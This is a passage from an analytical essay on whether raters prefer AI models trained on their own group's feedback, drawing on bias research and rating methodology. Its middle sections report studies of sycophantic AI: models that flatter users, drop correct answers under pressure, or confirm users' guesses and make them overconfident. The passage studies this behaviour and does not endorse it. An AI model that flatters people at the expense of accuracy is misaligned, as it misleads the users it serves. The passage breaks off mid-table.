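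Job-performance ratings avoid that problem, and researchers have long disputed the same ambiguity in them. Kraiger and Ford (1985), in *A meta-analysis of ratee race effects in performance ratings*, combined 74 studies of White raters and 14 of Black raters. Each group gave higher ratings to workers of its own race. After statistical correction, the correlation between sharing the rater's race and the rating received was 0.18 for White raters and 0.22 for Black raters. With equal numbers of Black and White workers, these correspond to gaps of about 0.37 and 0.45 standard deviations.

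The two figures suggest favouritism on both sides, but they came from largely separate sets of studies, so the Black and White raters were mostly judging different people. If the Black workers in the 14 studies with Black raters performed better than those in the 74 with White raters, even unbiased raters could have produced a similar pattern. The same problem would arise if each group of raters scored a different pair of AI models.

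Sackett and DuBois (1991), in *Rater-ratee race effects on performance evaluation*, challenged the conclusion that raters generally favour their own race. They used large civilian and military datasets that included workers assessed by both a Black and a White rater, so the two groups of raters could be compared on the same workers. Black and White supervisors both gave White workers higher ratings on average.

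Stauffer and Buckley (2005), in *The existence and nature of racial bias in supervisory ratings*, reanalysed these data and disagreed. Both groups of supervisors did rate White workers higher, but the gap was larger among White supervisors. It made little difference to White workers whether their supervisor was Black or White, while Black workers received lower ratings from White supervisors than from Black ones. Invented scores show how both papers could be describing the same ratings:

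| | White workers | Black workers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White supervisors | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Black supervisors | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |

Black supervisors in this table don't prefer Black workers, which was Sackett and DuBois's point. But the own-group advantage, calculated as for the AI models, is (0.4 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.15. Stauffer and Buckley were looking at this difference between the gaps. A researcher who checks only whether each group scores its own side higher can therefore miss an own-group advantage, because a general difference in favour of one side may hide it.

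The ratings don't show which supervisors are accurate. White supervisors may underrate Black workers by 0.3, Black supervisors may overrate them by 0.3, or both may be somewhat wrong. Supervisors may also have seen the same worker on different days or doing different tasks. Even the 0.1 gap on which both groups agree could be a difference in performance or a shared bias. Settling this would take a measure of the work that doesn't depend on a supervisor's opinion.

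AI models are easier to study in that respect. Every rater can read the same answer, and a researcher can assign answers to raters at random, so differences in what the raters saw cannot explain differences in their scores. It is still hard to tell whether the scores are accurate, because many prompts have no correct answer to check them against.

### Skating judges and Eurovision voters

Sports panels closely resemble the AI case because several judges watch the same performance and score it immediately. In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, Zitzewitz (2006) found that figure skating and ski jumping judges gave athletes from their own country higher scores than the other judges did.

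In a simplified example, suppose a French judge gives a French skater 5.7 and the rest of the panel averages 5.5. The judge also scores skaters from other countries 0.1 below the panel on average. The home premium is then 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Comparing scores for the same performance controls for the skater's quality, and comparing the judge's scores for foreign skaters with the panel's controls for the judge's strictness.

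The judges' bias varied with the stakes and with how closely others were watching. Their scores also depended on who else was on the panel. Ski-jumping judges tended to compensate when an athlete had a compatriot among the other judges, while skating judges appeared to trade votes. This is Zitzewitz's strongest evidence against explaining the premium as a matter of taste. French judges may have learned to value the style that French coaches teach, but a sincere preference for that style shouldn't change with the stakes, the scrutiny or the nationality of the other judges.

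This method identifies bias well, but much of the bias may come from incentives that AI raters don't have. A skating judge may owe the position to a national federation, and both benefit when a skater from their country wins a medal. Someone paid a few dollars to compare chatbots gains nothing if their group's model wins. The skating results are therefore more useful for showing how to detect favouritism than for estimating how much to expect from AI raters.

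The Eurovision Song Contest points towards the opposite conclusion. Countries award points to one another's songs and cannot vote for their own, and neighbours such as Greece and Cyprus are well known for exchanging high scores. Ginsburgh and Noury (2008), in *The Eurovision Song Contest. Is voting political or cultural?*, asked whether this was vote trading. In simplified form, their analysis explains the points that country *i* gives to country *j* like this:

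points from *i* to *j* = quality of *j*'s entry + closeness of *i* and *j* + points from *j* to *i* + other influences

If countries trade votes, the points that country *j* gives to country *i* should help predict the points that *i* gives to *j*, even after accounting for quality and for closeness in language and culture. Ginsburgh and Noury found that quality and closeness explained the votes better than trading did, which suggests that Greek and Cypriot voters may simply enjoy similar songs. An analyst who counted the exchanged votes without measuring closeness would have mistaken shared taste for vote trading.

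The result is stronger evidence against vote trading than against favouritism. Cultural closeness may lead people to like another country's music, but it may also lead them to like the country itself and vote for it regardless of the song. Both effects would show up in the closeness term. Voters know which country each song represents, and some have family there, so the analysis can't separate liking the song from liking the country. Voters would have to hear the songs without knowing where they came from to separate the two.

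The same problem affects any attempt to settle the AI question with statistical controls. Researchers could measure how closely each rater's values match those expressed in a model's answers, then check whether own-group preference disappears after controlling for this match. If it did, the match in values could explain the preference. But the raters who share their group's values most closely may also identify with the group most strongly, in which case the control would also remove some of the effect of favouritism.

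### From people to models

The argument for favouritism is fairly strong. People favour even meaningless groups, they extend some of this treatment to machines, and own-group effects appear among experienced judges who have plenty of real performance to assess. On this view, we should expect people who know which model is "theirs" to give it some advantage, and anyone who interprets that advantage as a sign that the model suits the group better would have the burden of proof.

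The main reply is that minimal-group experiments identify recipients only by a code number and a group, so any preference between them has to come from the group. An answer to a question about caring for an ageing parent gives a rater much more to judge, so the group's name may count for less. Tajfel's experiments show that favouritism can occur without any difference in substance, but not how much of a preference it explains when the substance also differs. The workplace studies can't show this either, because they lack an independent measure of performance.

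Group labels also matter. In all these settings, the judge knows, or believes they know, which side a person or machine is on. Raters who see answers without a group label have no declared in-group to favour, so favouritism is a less likely explanation of the ratings that Chen and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues collected. Group cues may still let raters guess the source, but a guess probably influences them less than being told. Experiments that attach party labels to policies or chatbots are closer to telling raters the source.

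It is also unclear whether raters would see a model trained on their group's feedback as a member of the group. A conservative may feel loyal to other conservatives but not to a program trained on several hundred conservatives' ratings. The robot experiments suggest that a name and a place of manufacture can be enough for people to treat a machine as one of their own. But those experiments used humanoid robots, which people may accept as group members more easily than a text-based model.

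The experiment by Zhuang and colleagues weakens the reply about unlabelled answers. Their participants had no declared group and still favoured an agent that had agreed with them about some dots. Similarly, if an unlabelled model's first answer matches a rater's view on immigration, the rater may score its next answer, about a spreadsheet formula, more generously. The higher score wouldn't show that the spreadsheet answer suited the rater better. It also wouldn't strictly be in-group favouritism, because the rater needn't believe that the model belongs to any group. Researchers could check for this effect by giving each answer to a rater who has seen nothing else from that model. If the own-group model's advantage on neutral questions then disappears, it came from earlier agreement and not from the answers themselves.

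## The case that a group's approval is not enough

Suppose a researcher has ruled out favouritism completely, so that raters neither know nor guess which model was trained on their group's feedback and respond only to the content of the answers. Even if members of group A still prefer model A, the third view holds that the model may not suit them, because people can like an answer for what it says and still be badly served by it.

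When raters prefer the model trained on their own group's feedback, part of that preference may come from the content of its answers. A false answer that pleases the group increases this part just as a well-suited answer does, so showing that raters liked the content is weaker evidence of successful alignment than showing that the content suits them.

### What people prefer and what they would endorse

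Imagine two models that help with essays, one trained on students' feedback and one on teachers'. The students' model writes the essay, while the teachers' model asks what the student wants to argue. A student with a deadline tonight will probably rate the first model higher, as an honest judgment of what it produced. By the end of the year, the student may wish they had used the other one. Philosophers would then say that the student preferred the first model but did not reflectively endorse that preference, meaning the student would not keep it after careful thought and with better information.

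Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A ranking leaves out those reasons, so a model trained only on rankings can't distinguish a student who values finished essays from one who was short of time. One remedy is to aim for informed preferences, which are what someone would want if they knew more and thought for longer. This works when the person lacks a fact, but less well when their values change. Someone who takes up an art form may come to care about different things without having been mistaken before, and people sometimes lower their expectations to suit oppressive circumstances. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no obvious way to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

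Economists have tried to filter out bad preferences, for example by ignoring choices that people make while addicted. As *Full-Stack Alignment* points out, such filters need an idea of what makes a choice good, which preference rankings can't supply. Splitting the feedback by group doesn't supply it either. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also criticizes fine-tuning methods for treating preferences as homogeneous and static, even within pluralist frameworks. A model trained on students' ratings from exam week would still follow those preferences during the holidays.

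How far ratings differ from what raters would endorse on reflection also depends on the question they are asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that annotators usually judge something narrower than what they like, such as how well an answer follows instructions. A student asked which answer would teach them more might choose the teachers' model, even in the moment.

There is some evidence that users can approve of an AI's responses without endorsing them on reflection. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, take over their moral judgements or lead them to act against their values. Serious cases were rare, with severe potential to distort beliefs appearing in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with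 moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received a thumbs-up more often than average. The team also found users who regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These were not necessarily the same users who gave a thumbs-up, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some users may want to defer to the assistant.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) gives a more direct comparison. In one experiment, people imagined themselves in a personal dispute and read either a flattering answer or a more critical one. The flattering answer scored 0.63 points higher for quality and made people 0.82 points more likely to return to the assistant. It also made them 2.08 points surer that they had been right and 1.34 points less willing to repair the relationship. People can therefore rate an answer higher even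 when it affects them in ways that many would want to know about before rating it. The figures don't show that anyone would regret preferring the flattering answer, since some relationships may not be worth repairing.

### Errors that trainers and raters share

Raters can't penalise a mistake they make themselves. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B believe that antibiotics cure colds. This is false, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. Model A, trained on group A's feedback, recommends antibiotics, while model B, trained on group B's, advises against them. Each rater gives 4 points to an answer that matches their belief and 3 to one that contradicts it.

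| | Model A | Model B | Preference for model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters from group A | 3.8 | 3.2 | +0.6 |
| Raters from group B | 3.2 | 3.8 | −0.6 |
| Correct answers to this question | 0% | 100% | |

The first score, for instance, is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8. The own-group advantage is 0.6 points, and none of it comes from favouritism. Using held-out raters, who gave none of the training feedback, doesn't solve the problem either, because 80% of them hold the same belief. The two groups' scores are symmetrical, so the researcher needs medical evidence to find out that only group B is right.

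Recruiting more raters makes the training worse, because majority voting removes individual slips but reinforces a mistake that most of the voters share. If one random member of group A chooses between the two answers, the false one wins 80% of the time. If five members vote, it wins 94% of the time, and with 25 voters it wins more than 99.9%.

A group's approval is poor evidence about how a model treats people outside the group, and they may be the ones harmed by an error its members share. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of annotators who mostly fail to notice antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images. A model trained on their judgements will probably cause harm, and raters like them will see nothing wrong with it. The paper's suggestions include choosing annotators from among the people most directly affected and sometimes giving those people a veto.

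Shared error is much less of a worry when the question concerns the group's own customs. If nearly everyone in Japan considers a certain wedding gift unlucky, it is a bad gift to bring to a Japanese wedding, because the shared belief makes it one. This is another reason to trust the native speakers in *CARE* on etiquette. Their agreement would be weaker evidence about the history of a custom, which a whole country can get wrong.

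Using a model can also strengthen the error. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. Both an ordinary chatbot and one told to confirm the person's guess made people less likely to find the rule, yet more confident. Participants who instead saw random examples that fitted the rule discovered it nearly five times as often as those with the ordinary chatbot. So if members of group A rate model A after using it for months, some of their approval may come from beliefs that the model has strengthened. Raters who have never used the model avoid this problem, but not the original error.

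### Whether training on a group's opinions teaches flattery

A group's feedback might accidentally teach a model sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. If raters reward answers that support their views, the model could learn those views, or it could learn to support whatever the user seems to believe. Members of the group might like either result equally.

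Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared approval with accuracy for individual users. They instructed three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly flattering or very flattering, and left a fourth with its default behaviour. When a simulated user kept pushing for another answer, accuracy was 81.9% for the objective version, 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the very flattering one. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version, and another 198 each used one for feedback on emails. Participants rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

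These people weren't approving of the errors, however. The accuracy figures came from a separate test, and questions such as whether to adopt a four-day week have no correct answer. Neither flattering version got significantly higher approval than the default. The study does show that a model can be more reliable under pressure without its users liking it more.

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, tested whether training a model towards a group's opinions changes this behaviour. They formed 13 groups from American survey data, based on politics, gender, education, income and marital status. Another language model rewrote each survey question as a user message and wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. The preferred reply supported the group's most common answer, and the rejected reply supported a different one. The researchers used 1,065 questions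 for training and another 265 for testing. Three people scored 30 of the models' answers, but only to check the automated scoring, so the study concerns opinions and behaviour rather than approval.

They adapted four open models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, to every group in three ways:

- **Prompting** left the model unchanged and added a line stating the user's group.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** trained the model to imitate the preferred replies.
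- **DPO** used the rejected replies as well.

This produced 156 adapted versions. Before DPO, the models favoured the group's most common answer on about 40% of the test questions, averaged over the groups. DPO raised this to 47%.

A model could improve on that measure just by learning answers that are popular with everyone. Zhao and colleagues therefore separately examined questions on which two groups' most common answers differed, counting how often a model chose its own group's answer and how often it chose the other group's. Before tuning, both figures were 29.1%, because the same model stood in for both groups. After DPO, the models chose their own group's answer 40.6% of the time and the other group's 28.0% of the time. If the models had only learned popular answers, both figures should have risen.

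Supervised fine-tuning gave 37.7% and 30.3%, while prompting gave 30.2% and 28.2%. With DPO, the gap was widest for politics, at 26.8 percentage points, and narrowest for marital status, at 7.2. This is close to a crossed design, with survey answers in place of raters, and is good evidence that tuning can make a model reproduce a group's particular opinions. The match is still far from complete, since even after DPO the models chose an answer that wasn't the most common one in either group about 31% of the time.

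The team measured sycophancy in seven ways, and none of the test prompts stated the user's group. Three measures used 200 Reddit posts by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. An automated judge scored how warmly the model affirmed the poster, how indirectly it gave its opinion and how fully it accepted the poster's account. The other four measures used factual questions. Two recorded how accuracy changed when the user hinted at an answer, and two recorded what happened when the user asked, "Are you sure?"

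The next table compares the Democratic and Republican versions on each measure, averaged over the four models. Both versions started from the same model, so the difference between their scores equals the difference between their shifts. A plus sign means the Democratic version scored higher.

| Measure | Prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms the author (1–5) | +0.26 | +0.18 | +0.27 |
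| Gives its opinion indirectly (1–5) | +0.09 | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| Accepts the author's account (1–5) | −0.02 | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy lost to misleading hints (points) | +1.3 | +4.7 | −1.4 |
| Accuracy gained over all hints, good and bad (points) | −1.1 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Correct answers changed to wrong ones when challenged (points) | 0.0 | +0.2 | −3.0 |
| Overall accuracy lost when challenged (points) | −0.3 | +1.9 | −4.2 |

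Only the results in the first row are consistent across all three methods. Misleading hints harmed the Democratic version more after supervised fine-tuning and the Republican version more after DPO, although both methods used the same survey answers. These results therefore don't show that one party's opinions make a model more sycophantic. Relative to the untuned models, DPO made the Democratic version more affirming in three of the four models and the Republican version less affirming in all four. The Democratic version also gave up fewer correct answers when challenged in every model.

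Results for all 13 groups after DPO show how uneven the changes were:

| Group | Survey match before | Survey match after | Affirms the author (1–5) | Correct answers changed to wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 53% | 2.93 | 10.1% |
| Republicans | 35% | 42% | 2.66 | 13.1% |
| Men | 41% | 44% | 2.76 | 12.0% |
| Women | 39% | 48% | 2.82 | 12.9% |
| High school or less | 39% | 45% | 2.72 | 13.2% |
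| Some college | 41% | 48% | 2.82 | 12.7% |
| College degree | 40% | 48% | 2.84 | 10.7% |
| Low income | 40% | 49% | 2.77 | 13.1% |
| Middle income | 41% | 47% | 2.78 | 11.9% |
| High income | 40% | 46% | 2.83 | 11.6% |
| Married or partnered | 40% | 45% | 2.78 | 12.4% |
| Previously married | 40% | 46% | 2.78 | 13.6% |
| Never married | 40% | 49% | 2.91 | 11.1% |

Affirmation scores are comparable only between groups of the same type, such as the two political groups, because posts were screened separately for each type. Of the seven measures, only affirmation and the two based on challenges varied between groups more than expected by chance. Each version was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

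The choice of method often mattered more than the group. All 52 versions trained with supervised fine-tuning became less indirect, typically by more than a point, and 81% became less affirming, but nearly all became more accepting of the author's account. They probably became less indirect because the training replies argued for a view without hedging. DPO compared two unhedged replies, so it did little to change the model's style, and the model stayed much closer to the original. DPO also improved the survey match more than supervised fine-tuning did in 83% of comparisons. Prompting barely improved the match, but it changed the sycophancy measures about as much as DPO did.

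The study gives only limited support to the idea that group training teaches flattery. Many shifts went in opposite directions, and some weren't flattery. In one post, a man had left work to be with his grandmother in hospital and later argued with his supervisor about his lunch break. A Democratic version reassured him and blamed his employer, while a Republican version defended workplace rules. The most similar training question asked whether people had reduced their hours to balance work and family, and the two groups preferred opposite answers. The models' responses may reflect different views about work and family, which is roughly what their developers would want.

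Flattery that works on everyone shouldn't produce an own-group advantage. If model A flatters all its users, group B will like it too, and this will appear in the crossed design as a general difference between the models. Flattery creates an own-group advantage only if it is tailored to the group, for instance if model A praises its users as though they all held group A's beliefs. Zhao and colleagues concealed the user's group in their prompts, so their tuned models could not treat members and outsiders differently.

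### Choosing a fact-checker from one's own side

Fact-checking has an outside standard that most questions about values lack. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two chatbots that checked political headlines. One searched left-leaning news sites and was instructed to express left-leaning principles, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in headlines on a 5-point scale, discussed them with a chatbot and rated them again.

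The researchers listed example sources for each bot, such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC for the left bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right bot, but didn't tell participants that the bots were liberal or conservative. Blue and red badges also marked each source's leaning during the conversations, and most people correctly perceived the bots' politics.

In the second experiment, participants could choose their bot. The left bot was chosen by 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right bot. So 35.8% of conservatives chose the other side's bot, compared with 11.2% of liberals. If we treat these choices like the ratings in the crossed design, the own-side preference is (88.8 − 35.8) / 2 = 26.5 percentage points. The moderates' choices suggest that the left bot's sources also appealed more broadly. But people chose before either bot answered anything,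 so they were judging the sources and not the quality of the answers.

People's choice of bot was a poor guide to accuracy. Across the two experiments, the left bot gave the correct verdict on 90–91% of false headlines and 88–91% of true ones, compared with 85–91% and 80–86% for the right bot. Choosing the bot closer to their politics therefore gave conservatives a slightly less accurate bot and liberals a slightly more accurate one.

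He and colleagues measured changes in trust, so their results don't show whether a politically matching bot made people's judgements more accurate. Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines by about 1 point and lowered trust in false ones by about 0.8, largely regardless of the bot's politics. When everyone used both bots, the matching bot raised trust in true headlines only negligibly more, and there was no such pattern for false headlines. Politics mattered most for true headlines that favoured the other side. Trust in these rose less when participants saw the bot as politically distant than when they saw it as fairly moderate.

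People also tended to believe the bots' mistakes. When a bot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about 1 point. When a bot called a false headline true, trust in the headline rose by 0.45 points in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. Participants clearly preferred a bot from their own side when choosing one, but they tended to believe a bot's verdict whether or not it was right.

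### Who may overrule a group

All of these arguments depend on somebody being able to tell when a group's approval is mistaken, which itself needs to be justified. A developer who overrules group A on the advice of its own staff has replaced one group's approval with another's, and the staff may share errors too. Sharma and colleagues worry about users approving of harmful conversations, but they also warn that an AI may disempower users by substituting its value judgements for theirs, even with good intentions.

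The objection is weaker on factual questions. A developer can refuse to recommend antibiotics for colds without claiming better values than group A, because medical evidence doesn't depend on either group's approval. The developer still has to show that the evidence is good, and experts can be wrong. The developer can also correct the error and still follow the group's preferences about everything else, including how gently the model delivers the correction.

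Questions of value have no comparable set of correct answers. If group A thinks an ageing parent should move in with the family, and group B would consider a care home first, neither has made a factual mistake. If members of group A still hold their view after learning what each option involves, an outsider who calls it an error is only expressing a different value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that in such cases a good assistant should help people make an informed choice and stay neutral about which option is best.

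They set a limit where other people's interests are at stake, because a good assistant would refuse to help one person harm another. They therefore want everyone affected to agree on the standards. That seems a fair way to decide what a model may do to outsiders, but it is less clear that outsiders should have a say in how a model advises group A about its own family life. The people affected may also never agree, and then somebody still has to decide whose objections count.

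Many real questions mix facts with values. Whether to ban single-use plastics depends on how much waste a ban would prevent and on how much inconvenience people will accept to prevent it. To separate the two, researchers could check the factual claims in each model's answers, give raters the results and ask them to rate the answers again. In the antibiotics example, suppose the correction reduces the share of group A holding the false belief from 80% to 30%. Model A's score then falls to 3.3 and model B's rises to 3.7, so group A now prefers model B. If group A still preferred model A after an effective correction, that would be better evidence that the preference reflected the group's values.

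The correction has to persuade people for the right reasons, though. Participants in the study by He and colleagues changed their minds after wrong verdicts as well as right ones, so a new rating might show only that people defer to whoever spoke last. Raters would need to see the evidence, have time to question it and perhaps give their final scores some days later.

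## Whether there is an own-group preference to explain

The three views disagree about what own-group preference means, but all assume it exists. A study can report this preference where there is none, usually because of problems with ratings that have nothing to do with AI. Most of these problems can be fixed, although some fixes require many raters.

### What goes into a rating

A simple statistical model treats each rating as a sum:

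rating = rater severity + prompt + model quality + own-group advantage (if the model is the rater's own) + error

The prompt matters because some questions get high scores whichever model answers them. Error covers everything else, such as a rater misreading an answer. In the invented example with groups A and B, group A starts at 3.8 and group B at 3.3, based on each group's severity and the average prompt. Model A's better quality adds 0.1 to its score from both groups, and each group adds 0.3 for its own model. Group A therefore gives model A 3.8 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 4.2, while group B gives it 3.3 + 0.1 = 3.4.

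In real data these effects vary between people and between prompts. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations by 252 people in the United States and India. In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they got back. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Neither group was unanimous, and other prompts may divide them much less.

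Homan and colleagues have data on over 100,000 pairings of a rater with a conversation, but these pairings are not independent. The average rater judged about 400 conversations, and an unusually strict rater will be strict in most of them. The researchers therefore use multilevel models, which estimate an average effect and how much it varies across raters and conversations.

Ignoring this can easily produce a false own-group preference. Suppose 50 people from each group compare two models on 40 prompts, and the true own-group advantage is zero. The standard deviation is 0.8 points for people's average preferences for one model over the other, and 1.5 points for their preferences on single prompts. The standard error of the own-group advantage, which is the typical size of a chance departure from zero, is 0.08. An analyst who treats all 4,000 comparisons as independent will calculate a standard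 error of only 0.024. At the usual 5% threshold, they will report a significant result in about 56% of such studies, and half of these false results will look like own-group preference. Averaging each person's preferences before comparing the groups, or using a multilevel model, avoids this mistake.

### When groups use the scale differently

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) found that Black participants rated the same comments as significantly more offensive than other racial groups did. Their analysis accounted for differences in offensiveness between comments, so the difference came from the raters. If the difference between raters was the same size for every comment, it would cancel out in a crossed design like any other difference in severity.

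Paired choices remove severity more directly. A rater who picks the better of two answers shown side by side has no scale on which to be strict or generous. If group A picks model A's answer 60% of the time and group B picks it 45% of the time, the own-group advantage is (60 − 45) / 2 = 7.5 percentage points. But a choice doesn't record how much better the answer was. Some people also tend to pick whichever answer comes first, so researchers should randomise the order.

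With ratings, severity cancels out only if it shifts every score equally. Suppose both groups think model A is better by the same amount, but group B avoids the ends of the scale. Group A might rate model A 0.4 points above model B, while group B rates it only 0.2 points above. The formula then gives an own-group advantage of (0.4 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.1, although the groups agree. If both groups thought model B was better by the same amount, the same habit would produce a false preference for the other group's model.

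Researchers can test for this with anchor answers, a fixed set of answers that everyone rates and neither model wrote. If group A gives three anchors 2, 3 and 4, and group B gives them 2.5, 3 and 3.5, group B is using half as much of the scale. Doubling the differences in group B's scores removes the false 0.1. This works only if the groups agree about how good the anchors are. Answers that contain arithmetic mistakes or ignore instructions are suitable. Answers about abortion are unsuitable because the groups might score them differently due to their values, and correcting for that could erase a real preference.

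Strictness can also depend on the subject. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) asked 60 people in 12 countries whether the AI in short scenarios was behaving badly. Most raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter about stereotypes than raters elsewhere, but raters in every country were lenient about a chatbot going along with a user's delusions. The majority verdict was the same in all 12 countries on only one of 11 questions. Anchors that test how strictly people judge factual mistakes may therefore reveal little about how strictly they judge stereotypes.

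Even the steps on a scale may not be evenly spaced. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) took AI-generated images rated from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful) and calculated, for each score, how often trained raters with written guidelines had called the images unsafe. Among East Asian raters, this proportion did not rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3, so stretching or shifting the group's scores wouldn't solve the problem. These raters still separated unsafe images from safe ones about as well as other groups did.

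The choice of standard also affected which groups seemed unusual. With trained raters as the standard, the link between higher scores and greater harm was weakest for groups of Latinx and East Asian raters. When Mishra and colleagues used the other ordinary raters' judgement instead, groups of Black raters matched it least. So if experts choose the anchors and decide how good each one is, they may mistake a group's different view of harm for poor use of the scale. Paired choices are safer when this risk is serious.

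### Held-out raters and a placebo test

Suppose 50 conservatives give feedback on a model's answers and later judge the finished model. They may prefer it because it has learned their personal tastes. If several of them like bullet points, for example, the model may use more bullet points, which other conservatives might find annoying. The study would then report that conservatives prefer the conservative model when only these 50 do. Using raters who gave no training feedback prevents this. The prompts should also be new, so that the model cannot score well by repeating answers approved during training.

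Small sets of feedback contain many such accidents. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), 40 people judged the safety of each of 990 chatbot conversations. For about a quarter of the conversations, nearly equal numbers answered "safe" and "unsafe". If only three people judged a conversation that divides opinion evenly, all three would agree a quarter of the time, and there would seem to be a clear consensus.

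Raters also contradict themselves. Aroyo and colleagues repeated the exercise four months later. Of the 19 people who took part both times, 11 gave different answers to the same question about the same conversation at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. The average rater gave about 10,000 answers in each round, so ten contradictions is few, but 3,199 is many. Two models can therefore differ because of who happened to rate which response, and when, even if the groups whose feedback trained them want the same things.

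A placebo test measures how much of an apparent group preference comes from fitting the particular people who gave feedback. Researchers split one group at random, train a model on each half's feedback, and test whether each half prefers its own model. Both halves come from the same group, so a group difference can't explain any preference they show. Suppose raters whose feedback trained the models prefer their own group's model by 0.25 points, while raters in the random halves prefer their own half's model by 0.15. Then about 0.15 of the 0.25 probably comes from fitting individuals, and the remaining 0.10 or so from the group difference. The comparison is fair only if each random half supplies as much feedback as each real group did.

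If held-out raters judge the placebo models, the expected own-half advantage is zero. Repeating the split many times shows how far the estimate can be from zero by chance. If more than about 5% of these placebo results are significant, the standard errors are too small, as they were for the analyst who treated 4,000 comparisons as independent.

Random variation in training can also lead a group to prefer its own model. Suppose group A likes longer answers, and model A's answers are longer only because of chance in its training run. Held-out members of group A will prefer model A, although their group's feedback didn't make its answers longer. Splitting a single group won't reveal this, because both halves like long answers equally. Training several models for each group, with different samples of members and different random starting points, makes such a coincidence much less likely.

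In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used random groups as a control in a related task. They trained a program to predict whether each of 5,002 Americans would call a comment toxic. The basic version had a separate component for each person. A second version added a shared component for each demographic group, and a third kept those components but shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes. The table gives some of the results as accuracy scores from 0 to 100, with toxic and non-toxic comments weighted equally.

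| People whose labels the program predicted | No groups | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | 59.39 | 60.44 | 60.52 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |

For people aged 18 to 24, adding real age groups seemed to improve the predictions by about a point. Adding random groups improved them just as much, so the gain, if it wasn't noise, came from the larger program, not from knowing people's ages. The differences between real and random groups were not statistically significant for gender, age, education or sexual orientation.

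Groups may still matter in training a language model. The program had already learned from each person's own labels, which may have left little for demographic information to add. Orlikowski and colleagues also tested it on the same people's labels for new comments, not on new people. A model trained for a group has to suit members who contributed no training data, and group membership could be more useful for that. The study is better evidence that researchers need a random control than that group-specific training would fail.

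### Who counts as a member

Studies usually recruit by asking people which category they belong to, but members of the same category can want different things, as Ali and colleagues' participants did. If 20% of the raters in each group have the other group's tastes, a true own-group advantage of 0.3 shrinks to 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.18, and detecting it takes almost three times as many raters. A study may therefore find no own-group preference because its categories were too broad.

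Researchers could instead recruit people by their attitudes or habits. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) describes a program that predicts how individuals will rate offensive text and how much they will disagree. The results suggest that questions about people's online preferences could reduce the need for demographic information. But recruiting by preferences can make an own-group preference trivial. If researchers define one group as people who like short answers, we would expect them to prefer a model trained on feedback from other people who like short answers.

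Recruitment can also create differences between the groups. If a study's conservatives come from one paid-survey website and its liberals from another, the two groups may also differ in age or in experience of rating AI. A preference for the "conservative" model could then be a preference of older people rather than of conservatives. Recruiting both groups the same way and comparing people of similar ages would reduce the problem. In the study by Aroyo and colleagues, raters from two recruitment pools differed somewhat, but not significantly, while the differences by country and gender were significant.

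Some quality checks make groups look more united than they are. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) tested a method that removes raters who agree too little with others. In one dataset of toxic comments, it removed 12 Republicans, 3 Democrats and 2 Independents, which raised agreement among Republicans from 0.185 to 0.307 (Krippendorff's alpha). In a second dataset, it removed almost equal numbers from each group.

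Some of the people removed may have been careless, but others may have had unusual opinions. A Republican who disagrees with most Republicans is less likely to prefer a model trained on Republicans' feedback, so removing such people could inflate the own-group advantage. Better reasons to exclude people are that they failed questions with a clear right answer or answered impossibly fast. Researchers should also set the exclusion rules before seeing the results and apply them equally to both groups.

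### How many raters a study needs

The number of raters depends mainly on how much people vary and how small an advantage the study needs to detect. Suppose the difference between a person's average ratings of model A and model B has a standard deviation of 0.8 across raters. With *n* raters in each group, the standard error of the own-group advantage is 0.8 / √(2*n*). For an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage at the 5% level, the advantage must be about 2.8 times its standard error. Rearranging gives:

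*n* = 2.8² × 0.8² / (2 × advantage²)

Detecting an advantage of 0.16 points requires 7.84 × 0.64 / 0.0512 = 98 raters per group. Detecting an advantage half that size requires four times as many.

| What the study must detect | Raters needed | Total |
|---|---|---|
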